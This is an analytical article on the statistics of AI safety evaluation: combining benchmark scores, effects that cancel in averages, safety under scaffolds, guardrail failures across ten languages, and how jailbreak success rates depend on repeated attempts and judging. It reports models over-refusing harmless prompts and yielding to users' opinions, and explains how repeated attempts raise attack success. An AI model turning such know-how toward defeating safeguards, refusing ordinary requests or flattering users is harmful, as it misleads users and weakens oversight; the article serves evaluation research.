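| Hazard | Safest | Middle | Least safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | X | Y | Z |
| Privacy | Y | Z | X |
| Self-harm | Z | X | Y |

If model X is safer than model Y on two hazards out of three, Y is safer than model Z on two, and Z is safer than X on two, then there is no safest model by majority vote across the hazards, because each one loses to another.

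Other procedures always produce a ranking but can be unstable. The Borda count gives a model one point for each rival it beats on each benchmark. Suppose model A beats model B on three of five benchmarks, so A wins by 3 points to 2. Then model C joins the leaderboard. On the three benchmarks that favour A, the order is A, B, C, and on the other two it is B, C, A. B now has 7 points and A has 6, so B ranks above A although neither model's results have changed.

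The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more candidates, no rule for combining rankings can always produce a consistent order, respect unanimous preferences, ignore irrelevant candidates like C, and avoid giving one voter all the power. *Beyond Arrow* (2026), which reviews this literature, cites 2024 work by Zhang and Hardt that used Arrow's theorem to identify a trade-off between diversity and stability in benchmarks with many tasks. A wider range of tasks can make the combined ranking more sensitive to small changes.

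*Beyond Arrow* studies one exception, where all the benchmarks fit one shared ordering of the models and each gives higher scores to models near some point on it. Majority votes among the benchmarks then can't produce a cycle. Tests of refusal and over-refusal might fit such an ordering, from the most permissive model to the strictest. Truthfulness tests probably wouldn't, since truthfulness was almost unrelated to strictness in the study of eight benchmarks.

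Averaging percentages avoids Arrow's theorem because percentages show how far apart the models are as well as their order. But the publisher must then assume that a 5-point difference on privacy is comparable to a 5-point difference on weapons. If the publisher rescales each benchmark so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 100, adding a new model can change the order of the old ones, as it did with the Borda count.

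### When one hazard makes up for another

For some tasks, strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) gives the example of identifying a person, where skill at recognising voices can help when the picture is poor. With safety hazards, good performance on one often doesn't make up for poor performance on another. If a chatbot reveals someone's private details, that person gets no benefit from its excellent record on misinformation.

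The formula for a composite determines how much of this compensation it allows. Suppose a steady model gives safe responses to 80% of prompts on each of four hazards, and an uneven model manages 98% on three hazards and 30% on the fourth:

| Way of combining | Steady model | Uneven model |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 80 | 81 |
| Geometric mean | 80 | 73 |
| Mean of the two worst hazards | 80 | 64 |
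| Minimum | 80 | 30 |

The arithmetic mean lets high scores fully offset a low one, so the model with uneven scores comes out slightly ahead. The geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, penalises the low score more. The minimum allows no offsetting, but it also doesn't reflect improvement on any hazard except the worst.

The geometric mean penalises unevenness only if the scores measure safety rather than failure. The uneven model's failure rates are 2%, 2%, 2% and 70%. Their geometric mean is 4.9%, compared with 20% for the steady model, so the uneven model looks about four times safer. If a model had no failures on one hazard, its composite failure rate would be zero however badly it did on the rest.

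Real models can be about as uneven as the invented one. In *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, Contreras (2026) tested 20 commercial models in ten areas. Claude Haiku 3.5 had the highest average, with 86.2% of its responses safe, but it scored 45.5% on privacy and impersonation. The top six models all averaged more than 83%, but none responded safely to even half of the privacy and impersonation prompts. The lowest-ranked model, Cohere's Command R, averaged 52.4% but scored 90.9% on misinformation.

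The privacy result should be read with some caution. Contreras works for Aymara, whose AI system wrote the prompts and scored the responses, although a human reviewer agreed with 93% of the scores in a sample. Under the policy, falsely attributing any words to a real person is a violation, but Contreras suggests that developers may regard some impersonation of public figures as satire, so some of the "failures" could reflect a disagreement about the rule. The models also date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the scores do not describe current products.

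Claude Haiku 3.5's score on privacy and impersonation is based on 10 safe responses to 22 prompts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 27% to 65%. Samples this small are a particular problem for the minimum score. If a model's true rate of safe responses were 90% in all ten areas, and each area had 22 prompts, its lowest score would average about 79% purely by chance. Publishers who report the minimum should therefore use enough prompts for each hazard to keep chance from lowering it much.

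Another option is to keep the mean and publish a measure of unevenness beside it. *The Flaw of Averages* proposes one called HARMONY. The method divides a benchmark into *k* subject areas and gives each one a closeness score, *K*, which is high if the model's result there is near its overall mean:

*K<sub>i</sub>* = exp(−((result<sub>*i*</sub> − mean) / *b*)²)

Here *b* sets how quickly closeness falls with distance. Each area's closeness, multiplied by its share of the items, then becomes a proportion *p<sub>i</sub>* of the total, and

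HARMONY = −Σ<sub>i</sub> *p<sub>i</sub>* log *p<sub>i</sub>* / log *k*

This is a form of entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread, normalised to run from 0 to 1. The steady model above scores 1, and the uneven model scores 0.79 using the paper's rule for *b*.

However, HARMONY can miss large differences between areas. Suppose a model scores 98% on two areas and 30% on two others, all of equal size. Its mean is 64%, and every result is 34 points from the mean, so all four areas have the same closeness and HARMONY is 1, the same as for the steady model. The range or standard deviation would show the difference, as would listing the results for each hazard, though a list takes more space. The 19 benchmarks in the study were also multiple-choice tests, mostly of knowledge and reasoning, so the measure may not work equally well for safety.

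### Averages of the worst cases

A model can also be uneven across prompts, behaving well on nearly all of them and terribly on a few. A tail average includes only the results from those few. The measure comes from finance, where banks use it to estimate how much they would lose on their worst days.

*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) used this approach to compare 11 models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three AI judges scored each response for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information. The researchers combined the four scores into a harm score *H* between 0 and 1, then converted it to a risk score, −log(1 − *H*), which has almost no upper limit. A harm score of 0.5 becomes a risk of 0.7, 0.9 becomes 2.3 and 0.99 becomes 4.6. They averaged the risk over all the prompts and over the worst 5% (about 45 prompts).

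A mean can hide a difference in severe failures. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost the same mean risk, at 0.46 and 0.45, but in the worst 5%, Claude's risk was higher, at 3.78 (95% interval 3.30 to 4.25) against Gemini's 3.50 (3.15 to 3.83). These intervals overlap considerably, so the evidence for a real difference between the two models is weak.

The rest of the results support the mean more than the paper's argument suggests. Ranking the 11 models by tail risk instead of mean risk swaps only those two neighbours. Abhishek and colleagues give gpt-oss-120b and a DeepSeek model as a second example of a changed decision, but these two rank seventh and eighth on both measures. They also report that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in tail risk, but no pair with similar means in the paper's main table differs that much.

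The tail figures are useful for a different reason. Multiplying a model's tail average by 5% and dividing by its mean gives the share of its total risk that comes from the worst prompts. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safest model in the test, the share is 53%. For Llama 3.1 405B, the riskiest, it is 19%. Most of the safest model's measured risk therefore comes from about 45 prompts, and a developer who wants to reduce it further should start by reading them. (Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the judges, but leaving out any single judge changed the tail ranking little or not at all.)

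A tail average still requires value judgments. The SHARP bias score weights the severity of bias at 0.65 and the number of kinds of bias at 0.35. Abhishek and colleagues acknowledge that these weights express preferences about risk and that other users may choose different ones. A model can also score well on the measure by evading questions, since a refusal usually contains little bias or misinformation.

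### What composites do well

A composite score is short enough to fit in a headline or a procurement form. It can also limit selective reporting. A developer with separate scores for ten hazards can advertise the best three, but a composite with weights fixed in advance also includes the bad results.

Averaging also reduces noise. If a test has 100 prompts for each of ten hazards and a model fails on 10% of the prompts for each hazard, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points for each hazard but less than 2 for the mean of all ten. Small differences between models may be detectable only in the mean.

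In the test of 20 models, the average score separates the first model from the last, which are 34 points apart, but not the top six, which are within about 3 points of one another. In the original analysis, Contreras found no statistically significant difference between any two models' averages. But that analysis treated the large differences between the ten areas as random noise, even though every model faced the same areas. Removing those differences, which is possible from the published statistics, cuts the gap needed for a significant difference between two models from about 41 points to about 21.

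Composites can also predict rankings well. Ai2 found that a benchmark's plain average was slightly better than Ai2's more elaborate method at ranking models on questions randomly held back from the analysis. Ai2's method predicted individual answers better, getting 79% right, compared with 70% for a forecast based on the model's average. The average may therefore be the better choice for someone who only needs to know which model will do better on more questions of the same kind.

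The reliability of a composite's ranking depends on how its component scores correlate. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench rank models so similarly that their relative weights hardly matter. When a composite also includes an over-refusal test, on which the strictest models do worst, the weights can determine which model ranks first.

In such cases, reporting separate scores needn't take much more testing. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built a 25-item test for each of their three factors, using less than 2% of the original items in total. For models not used to choose the items, the short tests' rankings correlated with the full results at 0.94 for refusal strictness, 0.83 for truthfulness and 0.89 for contextual harm. The items may need replacing as models change, but a tester who can run 75 prompts can report three scores instead of one.

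## Opposite effects that cancel in an average

Cancellation, in which gains and losses offset each other in an average, can hide a large change in an AI system's behaviour.

Suppose an update lowers a chatbot's failure rate on medical questions from 20% to 12% and raises it on legal questions from 20% to 28%. If half the test questions are medical and half are legal, the overall rate is 20% before and after. A developer who saw only the overall rate would think the update had done nothing, although people with legal questions would face 40% more failures.

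### Interaction

Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. In this example, the effect of the update depends on the subject of the question. If the update changes the failure rate by *d*<sub>1</sub> points on medical questions and *d*<sub>2</sub> points on legal ones, and medical questions make up a share *w* of the test, then

average effect = *w* × *d*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *w*) × *d*<sub>2</sub>

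interaction = *d*<sub>1</sub> − *d*<sub>2</sub>

When two equally weighted effects are −8 and +8 points, their average is zero and the interaction, which is the difference between them, is 16 points in size. The interaction can't be calculated from the average alone. *Causal quartets* (2023) illustrates that very different patterns of effects can have the same average. An average of zero could mean that nothing changed, that many small changes offset each other, or that a few large ones did.

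A bigger test would measure the average effect more precisely, but the two 8-point effects would still cancel out in that average. With 500 questions per subject for each version, the 95% confidence interval for the average effect runs from −3.5 to 3.5 points. With 50,000, it runs from −0.35 to 0.35, so the developer would be very sure that the average effect is close to zero.

Statisticians separate interactions into two kinds, a distinction that *Multiple testing when many p-values are uniformly conservative* (2017) traces to a 1985 paper by Gail and Simon. In a quantitative interaction, the effects differ in size but have the same sign. In a qualitative interaction, some groups benefit and others are harmed, so only this kind can make effects cancel in an average.

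Whether there is a quantitative interaction can depend on whether effects are measured as differences or ratios. If an update cuts one failure rate from 40% to 20% and another from 4% to 2%, the reductions differ by 18 percentage points, but both rates halve. A qualitative interaction doesn't have this ambiguity, because a failure rate that rises in absolute terms also rises in relative terms. *Nonparametric tests of treatment effect homogeneity for policy-makers* (2024) adds that qualitative interactions may matter more for policy, because they show that a treatment needs to be targeted to avoid harm.

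Some procedures are bad at detecting opposite effects that cancel. The method in *Detecting Heterogeneous Treatment Effect with Instrumental Variables* (2019) tests for an overall effect first and looks for differences between groups only if it finds one. It performed poorly in simulations with equal and opposite effects because the overall effect was near zero, so the search often ended there. A safety team that breaks down its results by group only when the headline score has moved follows the same procedure.

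### Equivalence tests

A test that finds no significant difference between two systems may simply have been too small to find one. An equivalence test asks for positive evidence that the difference is small. The tester chooses a margin in advance, such as 2 percentage points either way, and declares the systems equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside it. (The 90% interval corresponds to two one-sided tests at the usual 5% level, one for each end of the margin.)

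This is an improvement on "no significant difference", but it applies only to the quantity tested. In the medical and legal example, 500 questions per subject give a 90% interval of about −2.9 to 2.9 points, so the update fails the test. With 2,000 questions per subject, the interval is −1.5 to 1.5 and the update passes. The two versions are then equivalent on average, but not for someone who asks only medical or only legal questions.

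### Six models in three scaffolds

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, used an equivalence test to find out whether safety scores still hold when developers put a model inside a scaffold. Gringras registered the hypotheses and analysis plan publicly before collecting the data, then ran six models on four benchmarks, each in four ways:

- **Direct:** the model receives the question and answers it.
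- **ReAct:** the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools, here a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad.
- **Multi-agent:** a second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first copy may revise it once.
- **Map-reduce:** the model splits the question into smaller ones, separate calls to the model answer those, and a final call combines the answers.

The benchmarks were BBQ for social bias, TruthfulQA for common misconceptions, a set of opinion questions for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and a mix of XSTest and OR-Bench for refusal. After exclusions, 60,112 scored responses remained. The largest exclusion was 2,000 sycophancy responses that should have come from Gemini 3 Pro but came from an older Gemini model, so the sycophancy results cover five models.

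With the direct method, 75.9% of responses were safe. ReAct and multi-agent each lowered this by 0.8 points, and both passed the equivalence test with a margin of 2 points. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one extra unsafe response for every 14 questions.

A reader could take this to mean that two of the scaffolds are harmless. The results for each benchmark are less reassuring. Positive numbers mean safer responses than with the direct method:

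| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.21 | −7.55 | −8.31 |
| Sycophancy | +0.28 | +2.06 | +0.24 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.63 | +4.13 | −19.35 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.24 | −0.48 | +6.68 |
| All four | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

Only four of the 12 combinations of scaffold and benchmark passed the equivalence test. The multi-agent scaffold passed overall largely because a loss on BBQ offset gains on TruthfulQA and sycophancy. It would have failed with more questions about bias and fewer about misconceptions.

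The BBQ loss is itself an average of opposite effects. Half of BBQ's questions come with a passage that settles the answer. The other half are ambiguous, and the right answer is that nobody can tell. With the multi-agent scaffold, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on the clear questions and rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on the ambiguous ones. The critic apparently made models more inclined to say they couldn't tell, whether or not the passage settled the answer.

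The map-reduce gain on refusal also needs careful interpretation, because 375 of the benchmark's 500 prompts are harmless and 125 are harmful. A scaffold that made models 10 percentage points more likely to comply with any prompt would therefore raise the score by 5 points. Map-reduce seems to have had some of this effect. Under it, GPT-5.2 wrongly refused 37.1% of harmless prompts, down from 57.1%, but Llama 4 Maverick correctly refused 83.2% of harmful ones, down from 94.4%.

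Gringras also calculated how much of the variation in outcomes each factor explains. The choice of benchmark explains 15.1% and the choice of scaffold 0.5%. The scaffold figure measures average effects, in which opposite effects can cancel, so a small value doesn't mean that scaffolds matter little. The interaction between scaffold and benchmark explains 1.5%, and DeepSeek V3.2's accuracy on TruthfulQA differed by 47.5 points between its best and worst scaffolds.

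Changes can cancel even within a single set of questions. As a control, Gringras asked all six models 500 factual questions about AI. Map-reduce lowered their overall accuracy by only 0.8 points, but 30.9% of the answers switched between right and wrong. Of the 3,000 answers, roughly 450 went from wrong to right and 475 from right to wrong. The scaffold may not be responsible for all of the switching, because some answers would probably also change if someone ran the same test twice.

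### Opposite effects on the same sycophancy questions

The clearest cancellation was in the sycophancy results for map-reduce. The table gives the percentage of answers that resisted the user's stated opinion:

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0 | 29.8 | +18.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 45.8 | +3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 33.4 | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 30.4 | −4.2 |
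| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 32.2 | −16.8 |
| All five | 33.8 | 34.2 | +0.4 |

The changes average 0.4 points, but their average size, ignoring sign, is 8.9 points. A company that used the pooled result to decide whether to run Opus in this scaffold would expect no change, but the model would give in to users on 68% of such questions instead of 51%.

The two large changes are unlikely to be due to chance. If the answers are independent, the 95% intervals are about −23 to −11 points for Opus and +14 to +24 points for Llama. The other three changes are small enough to be noise. The result is good evidence that map-reduce can push different models in opposite directions, but it doesn't show that every model responds differently.

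Map-reduce also narrowed the gap between the highest and lowest scores from 38 points to 16, because the most resistant model lost the most and the least resistant one gained the most. A model that starts at 11% has little room to fall, which may explain part of the pattern.

Gringras looked for a further explanation in the smaller questions that the models wrote for themselves, which sometimes repeated the user's political leaning, values or opinions. Opus repeated these details on 50.4% of items and Llama on 25.8%. Opus resisted the user's opinion 18.7% of the time when it repeated them and 46.0% of the time when it didn't. Across all five models, sycophancy rose by 6.2 points on items where the details reappeared and fell by 4.3 points on the rest, so the two effects nearly cancelled in the average.

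This analysis came after the results were in, and it divides the items by something the models produced during the test. The items on which a model repeats the user's politics may be those on which it would have given in anyway, so Gringras treats the link as an association.

### How the answer options got lost

The 7.3-point loss under map-reduce has a better-tested explanation. BBQ, TruthfulQA and the sycophancy questions are multiple-choice, and map-reduce tends to drop the answer options when it splits up a question. Gringras recorded the input to each model call and found signs of answer options in 75 of the 150 inputs to the splitting step (some prompts had no options to begin with), but in only 8 of the 423 inputs to the calls that answered the smaller questions. The final call received the original question with its options, but it had to combine answers that the model had written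 without them.

To test this explanation, Gringras put the options back into every call and reran 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA with five models. Opus had answered 189 correctly with the direct method and 157 under map-reduce. With the options restored, it answered 186 correctly, recovering 91% of the loss. DeepSeek recovered 66%, Mistral 63% and GPT-5.2 40%. Llama recovered nothing, and its number of correct answers went from 158 to 143.

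Losing the options therefore accounts for much of the damage in some models but not in others. The restored prompts also included an instruction to consider the options, which could account for part of the recovery. The experiment left out the sycophancy questions, so it can't explain why Opus and Llama moved in opposite directions on them.

### Multiple-choice and open-ended questions

If losing the options changes the score, the format of a question may matter even without a scaffold. Gringras gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form:

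| Benchmark | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The open-ended form gave higher scores than the multiple-choice form on the three safety benchmarks but a lower score on general knowledge, so no single correction could convert scores from one format to the other. The format also changed which model led on sycophancy. GPT-5.2 scored 57.1% to Opus's 42.1% in multiple-choice form, but 60.0% to Opus's 75.0% in open-ended form. Each ordering is uncertain on its own because the comparison used only 70 sycophancy questions.

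Some of these differences could come from lenient scoring, so they don't show that models behave more safely when they write freely. A program marked the multiple-choice answers against a key, while another language model judged the open-ended ones. Gringras's checks found no sign of leniency on 30 BBQ answers, but that is a small sample. Gringras fixed the design of this experiment before running it, but after seeing the main results.

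### How reliable a combined ranking is

If models respond differently to each benchmark and scaffold, their order on a combined score may depend on which ones the tester picked. Generalisability theory, which educational researchers developed for exams, measures this with a coefficient:

*G* = *σ*²<sub>model</sub> / (*σ*²<sub>model</sub> + *σ*²<sub>error</sub>)

Here *σ*²<sub>model</sub> is the variance of the lasting differences between models, and *σ*²<sub>error</sub> is the variance from the particular benchmarks and scaffolds in the test. A *G* of 1 means the ranking would stay the same with different benchmarks and scaffolds, and a *G* of 0 means it depends entirely on which ones are used.

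Gringras estimated *G* at 0.251. Lasting differences between models had a standard deviation of about 2.6 points in the combined score, while the choice of tests added an error of about 4.5 points. The interaction between model and benchmark was the largest source of this error, so adding benchmarks would reduce it. Gringras projected that 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds would raise *G* to 0.51.

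However, the 95% interval for *G* runs from 0 to 0.879, which covers everything from a useless ranking to a very good one. The interval is wide because the calculation used only five models. The estimate also moves a lot with small changes to the data. It is 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, 0.37 with a method that can include Gemini, and 0 before the exclusions.

Gringras concludes that such an interval can't justify using one combined score to decide whether to release a model. That is reasonable for this score, but 0.251 doesn't prove that combined scores are unreliable, because the same data are compatible with a reliable one. The coefficient also concerns the models' order, and even a perfectly reliable ranking doesn't show whether a given model is safe enough to release.

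### Limits of the scaffold study

Claude Opus 4.6, one of the tested models, wrote most of the software that ran the tests, which could have given it an advantage if the prompts or answer formats happened to suit it. Gringras used the same code and scoring rules for every model, and Opus had one of the largest losses under map-reduce, which doesn't look like favouritism. Leaving Opus out reduces the pooled map-reduce loss from 7.3 to 5.6 points, but the differences between models remain statistically significant.

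Leaving out Opus also removes the cancellation. The average change in sycophancy under map-reduce would then be a gain of about 4.8 points instead of 0.4. The average was near zero partly because of which five models happened to be tested.

Gringras lists several departures from the study's registered plan, including the addition of a sixth model and a simpler statistical method. The original sycophancy questions tested factual knowledge, so Gringras replaced them and kept the old ones as the control described above. An earlier Claude model wrote the replacements, which could bias the results for or against Opus. The scaffolds were also simpler than commercial ones, and the models date from February 2026, so the effect sizes may not carry over to current products. An independent team would need to repeat the work with software written by another model or a person.

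### Training against gender bias

Safety training can also have opposite effects on different questions. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* examined whether training a model against gender bias changes how it treats other characteristics, such as age, religion and disability. The researchers trained three small open-weight models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B) on 3,847 gender questions from BBQ. They used direct preference optimisation, a method that shows a model pairs of answers and makes it more likely to give the preferred one. They measured each model's accuracy before and after training, using BBQ's other questions and gender questions they had held back.

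In the pooled results, accuracy rose for every characteristic in all three models, by an average of 14.5 points for Mistral, 7.6 for Llama and 3.7 for Qwen. These averages include the gender questions used in training. Without any gender questions, the average gains are 13.0, 5.9 and 3.6 points.

Separating the clear questions from the ambiguous ones changes the picture, most of all for questions about physical appearance:

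| Physical appearance | Clear questions | Ambiguous questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +25.13 | −11.02 | +6.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +20.25 | −14.34 | +2.98 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +8.75 | −2.41 | +3.18 |

After training, the models were better at naming the right person when the passage identified one, but more likely to guess when it didn't, instead of saying that they couldn't tell. The multi-agent scaffold had the opposite effects on the same benchmark. The changes from training are arguably worse for fairness, because models that pick someone without evidence often pick the person who fits a stereotype.

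Llama also got worse on ambiguous questions about sexual orientation (by 5.6 points) and disability (by 4.0). The other two models showed no statistically significant loss on either. The evidence for Qwen is weaker than for the others because its drop on physical appearance is only about 19 of 788 answers, and the published significance levels for its ambiguous questions include an impossible value of 1.611.

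On ambiguous questions, Llama's changes for the nine characteristics other than gender almost cancel out. They range from a gain of 11.6 points for race to a loss of 14.3 points for physical appearance, and their average is a gain of 0.3 points. The published average for Llama on ambiguous questions is 3.7 points, but nearly all of that comes from the gender questions the researchers used for training and a similar set they had held back.

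*Intra-Fairness Dynamics* calls its findings an instance of Simpson's paradox. Strictly, they aren't, because accuracy rose on clear questions and fell on ambiguous ones instead of falling on both.

The mix of questions also hardly changed. Mistral gave more answers in a valid format after training, which reduced the share of ambiguous questions among its scored answers on physical appearance from 51.5% to 50.0%. By Kitagawa's method, this shift contributed about −0.3 points to the 6.45-point gain. Standardising the results would therefore still hide the losses.

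The study trained and tested the models on the same benchmark, so part of the improvement may come from the models learning how BBQ questions work. It also used only one training method. The losses show that this side effect can happen, but they give little indication of how often it happens in the much larger models that companies sell.

### Safeguards in ten languages

Researchers have often found that safeguards work less well in languages with little training data, such as Swahili and Javanese. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested whether this holds for all models. They sent the 315 harmful prompts in the MultiJail benchmark, each in ten languages, ten times to each of 61 configurations of 16 commercial models. The configurations of a model differ only in settings that control how random its answers are. GPT-5.2 classified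 the 1.9 million responses as safe or unsafe, and two human evaluators agreed with its classifications on 93% and 97% of a sample of 300.

Across all languages, failure rates ranged from 2.3% for the safest configuration to 28.1% for the least safe. The GPT models often followed the expected pattern, with their highest failure rates in Swahili or Javanese. But 22 of the 61 configurations failed most often in English. These were all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, all four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude configurations.

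Grok had a large gap between languages, failing on 22.0% of prompts in English, 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. The gap was widest for the versions that don't reason before answering, which failed on 35.4% of prompts in English and 18.8% in Bengali. The reasoning versions failed on 10.0% in English and 6.8% in Bengali.

In the pooled results, English was the least safe of the ten languages. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to Grok, which supplied about a quarter of the configurations. Grok's results add about 2.5 points to the pooled gap between English and Bengali. To offset that, the other families together would have to be 3.5 points safer in English than in Bengali. A test with fewer Grok configurations could have ranked the languages differently, even if each model had behaved exactly as it did in this one.

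The count of 22 comes from 61 configurations that aren't independent pieces of evidence, because different settings of one model tend to give similar results. With one configuration per model, English was the least safe language for six of 16 models. DeepSeek failed on only about 3% of responses, equivalent to nine or ten of the 315 prompts in each language, so a few prompts could decide which language was least safe.

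Misunderstanding the question seems to explain little of why Grok appeared safer in other languages than in English. Zhang and colleagues checked its responses in English and three other languages for signs of misunderstanding and found few. Correcting for them changed the failure rates by less than a point, and the rate in English remained 6 to 9 points higher than in the others.

Translation errors don't explain the gap well either. In Bengali, a request to hot-wire a car became a request to warm one up, and only 43% of the responses counted as safe. Errors like this make the translated prompts look more dangerous, so they would hide Grok's pattern rather than create it. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali found noticeable problems in 11% of the translations they rated, but translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in how much harder a prompt was in translation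 than in English.

Zhang and colleagues separated these influences with an extended form of item response theory:

chance of a safe response = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*α*(*θ* + *δ* − *β* − *γ* − *τ*)</sup>)

As in the simpler version, *θ* is the model's general safety, and *β* and *α* are the prompt's difficulty and discrimination. *γ* is the extra difficulty of a language for all models and prompts. The two interaction terms are *δ*, which measures how much safer a particular model is in a particular language than in English, and *τ*, which measures how much harder a particular prompt is in that language.

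Leaving out *τ* lowered the score for predicting held-back results from 0.939 to 0.887, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Prompts about theft and weapons had some of the largest language-specific difficulties. A single failure rate for each language averages over these differences.

The researchers also found that one factor accounts for most of the differences between models across MultiJail's 18 kinds of harm. This is compatible with the evidence that safety isn't one quality, because MultiJail contains almost only harmful requests and so measures little besides willingness to refuse. Models can refuse consistently across kinds of harm and still differ in truthfulness, over-refusal, or which language weakens their safeguards.

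Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on XSafety, a benchmark with different prompts and six different languages, using the 53 configurations that still worked. English was the least safe language for 22 of them, the same number as in the first test, but only because eight GPT configurations joined the group and eight Grok configurations left it. The second test supports the claim that some models are least safe in English, but suggests that the prompts and languages compared affect which models those are.

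## Repeated attempts and the judging of failures

Two teams can test the same model on the same harmful prompts and publish very different attack success rates. Answer formats and scaffolds change how a model responds, but the number of attempts and the choice of judge can change the published rate even if the model behaves the same way in both tests.

### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out two conditions for comparing attack success rates. They treat each published rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity, the estimand, which depends on what counts as a harmful response, which requests the test should represent and what the attacker may do. The first condition, conceptual coherence, is that it makes sense to compare the two estimands. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate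 measures its estimand well.

A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail the first condition, no matter how many patients took part. If the trial used three years for both drugs but lost track of more patients on one of them, it would fail the second.

In studies of jailbreaks, the attack success rate is usually the share of harmful goals that testers achieved, possibly after hundreds of attempts at each one. More specific labels don't always make clear how a rate was calculated. Suppose one attack works on half of the prompts and another works on the other half. Some researchers would report a "top-1" rate of 100%, because each prompt is vulnerable to one of the attacks. Others would report 50%, the rate for the best single attack. Chouldechova and colleagues found that two well-known papers used the same label for different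 calculations.

A test's prompts can make its measurements invalid. Chu and colleagues studied 17 attacks and reported success rates above 80% for two GPT models on ten prompts that were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues compared these prompts with the rules and concluded that answering one would clearly break the rules, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Many of the prompts asked whether the model could do something, so a model could "fail" by saying yes.

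### At least one failure in *k* attempts

If a model fails on a prompt with chance *p* each time, it passes a single attempt with chance 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, it passes all *k* of them with chance (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. Therefore

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 1% chance of failure per attempt, which grows to about a 60% chance of at least one failure over 90 attempts.

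The number of attempts can also reverse a ranking. Suppose that model A fails on every prompt with a chance of 5%, while model B always fails on 10% of prompts and never on the rest. The table gives the share of prompts that count as failures under two rules:

| Attempts per prompt | A, if one failure is enough | A, if every attempt must fail | B, under either rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 10% |
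| 3 | 14% | 0.01% | 10% |
| 10 | 40% | almost 0% | 10% |
| 50 | 92% | almost 0% | 10% |

How models A and B compare depends on the number of attempts and the rule for counting failures. After one attempt, B looks twice as bad as A. After 50, A looks nine times as bad as B if a single failure counts against a model. Under the stricter rule, which *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses to measure how consistently an attack works, A looks almost perfect.

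Nguyen and colleagues found a reversal of this kind between two attack methods on one small open-weight model. When the first method could generate up to 25 responses per request and the second generated one, the first led by 32 percentage points. When both could generate up to five, the first trailed by 50 points. The first method also ran fewer separate searches in the second comparison, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. The test used only 50 requests, but a swing of 82 points is far too large to be noise.

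### The best of 392 responses

Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison of two attack methods on Llama 2 13B, a 2023 model. The methods had success rates of 0.89 and 0.31, and the original researchers concluded that the first was more effective. But they had scored the most harmful-looking of 392 responses to each prompt for the first method (eight under each of 49 settings) and only one response to each prompt for the second.

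If each attempt has a 1% chance of failure, 392 independent attempts have a 98% chance of producing at least one failure. The comparison therefore doesn't show which method works better. A fairer comparison would have taken the best of 392 responses for both methods. The example shows how unequal numbers of attempts can distort a comparison, but the model is too old for the results to show how well current models resist attacks.

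Chouldechova and colleagues then asked two Llama 2 models the same 100 harmful questions, collecting 49 responses to each question under each setting. The failure rate for a single response stayed near 20% under most settings, but the share of questions with at least one failure in 49 responses rose as the settings made the responses more random. Randomness lowered the chance of failure on many questions and raised it slightly above zero on others, so the average barely moved. If a model always fails on the same fifth of questions and never on the rest, its rate stays at 20% after 49 attempts. A model that fails a fifth of the time on every question has the same single-response rate, but 49 attempts would produce at least one failure on nearly all of them.

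The same mismatch can make an elaborate attack look better than it is. Chu and colleagues gave each of their 17 attacks about 50 attempts but sent each unaltered prompt only once. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each unaltered prompt 50 times to Llama 2 7B, 83% of the prompts drew at least one harmful response. The best of the 17 attacks had scored 88% on that model. The two groups used different judges, so the 5-point gap isn't exact, but most of that attack's apparent advantage seems to have come from the extra attempts.

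### Why the average cannot predict repeated attempts

Putting a published one-attempt rate into the formula to calculate the risk after 100 attempts usually gives too high a figure, because *p* differs between prompts. The right calculation applies the formula to each prompt and then averages the results. If attempts on each prompt are independent, this result can't be higher than the figure from the average *p*, and it can be much lower.

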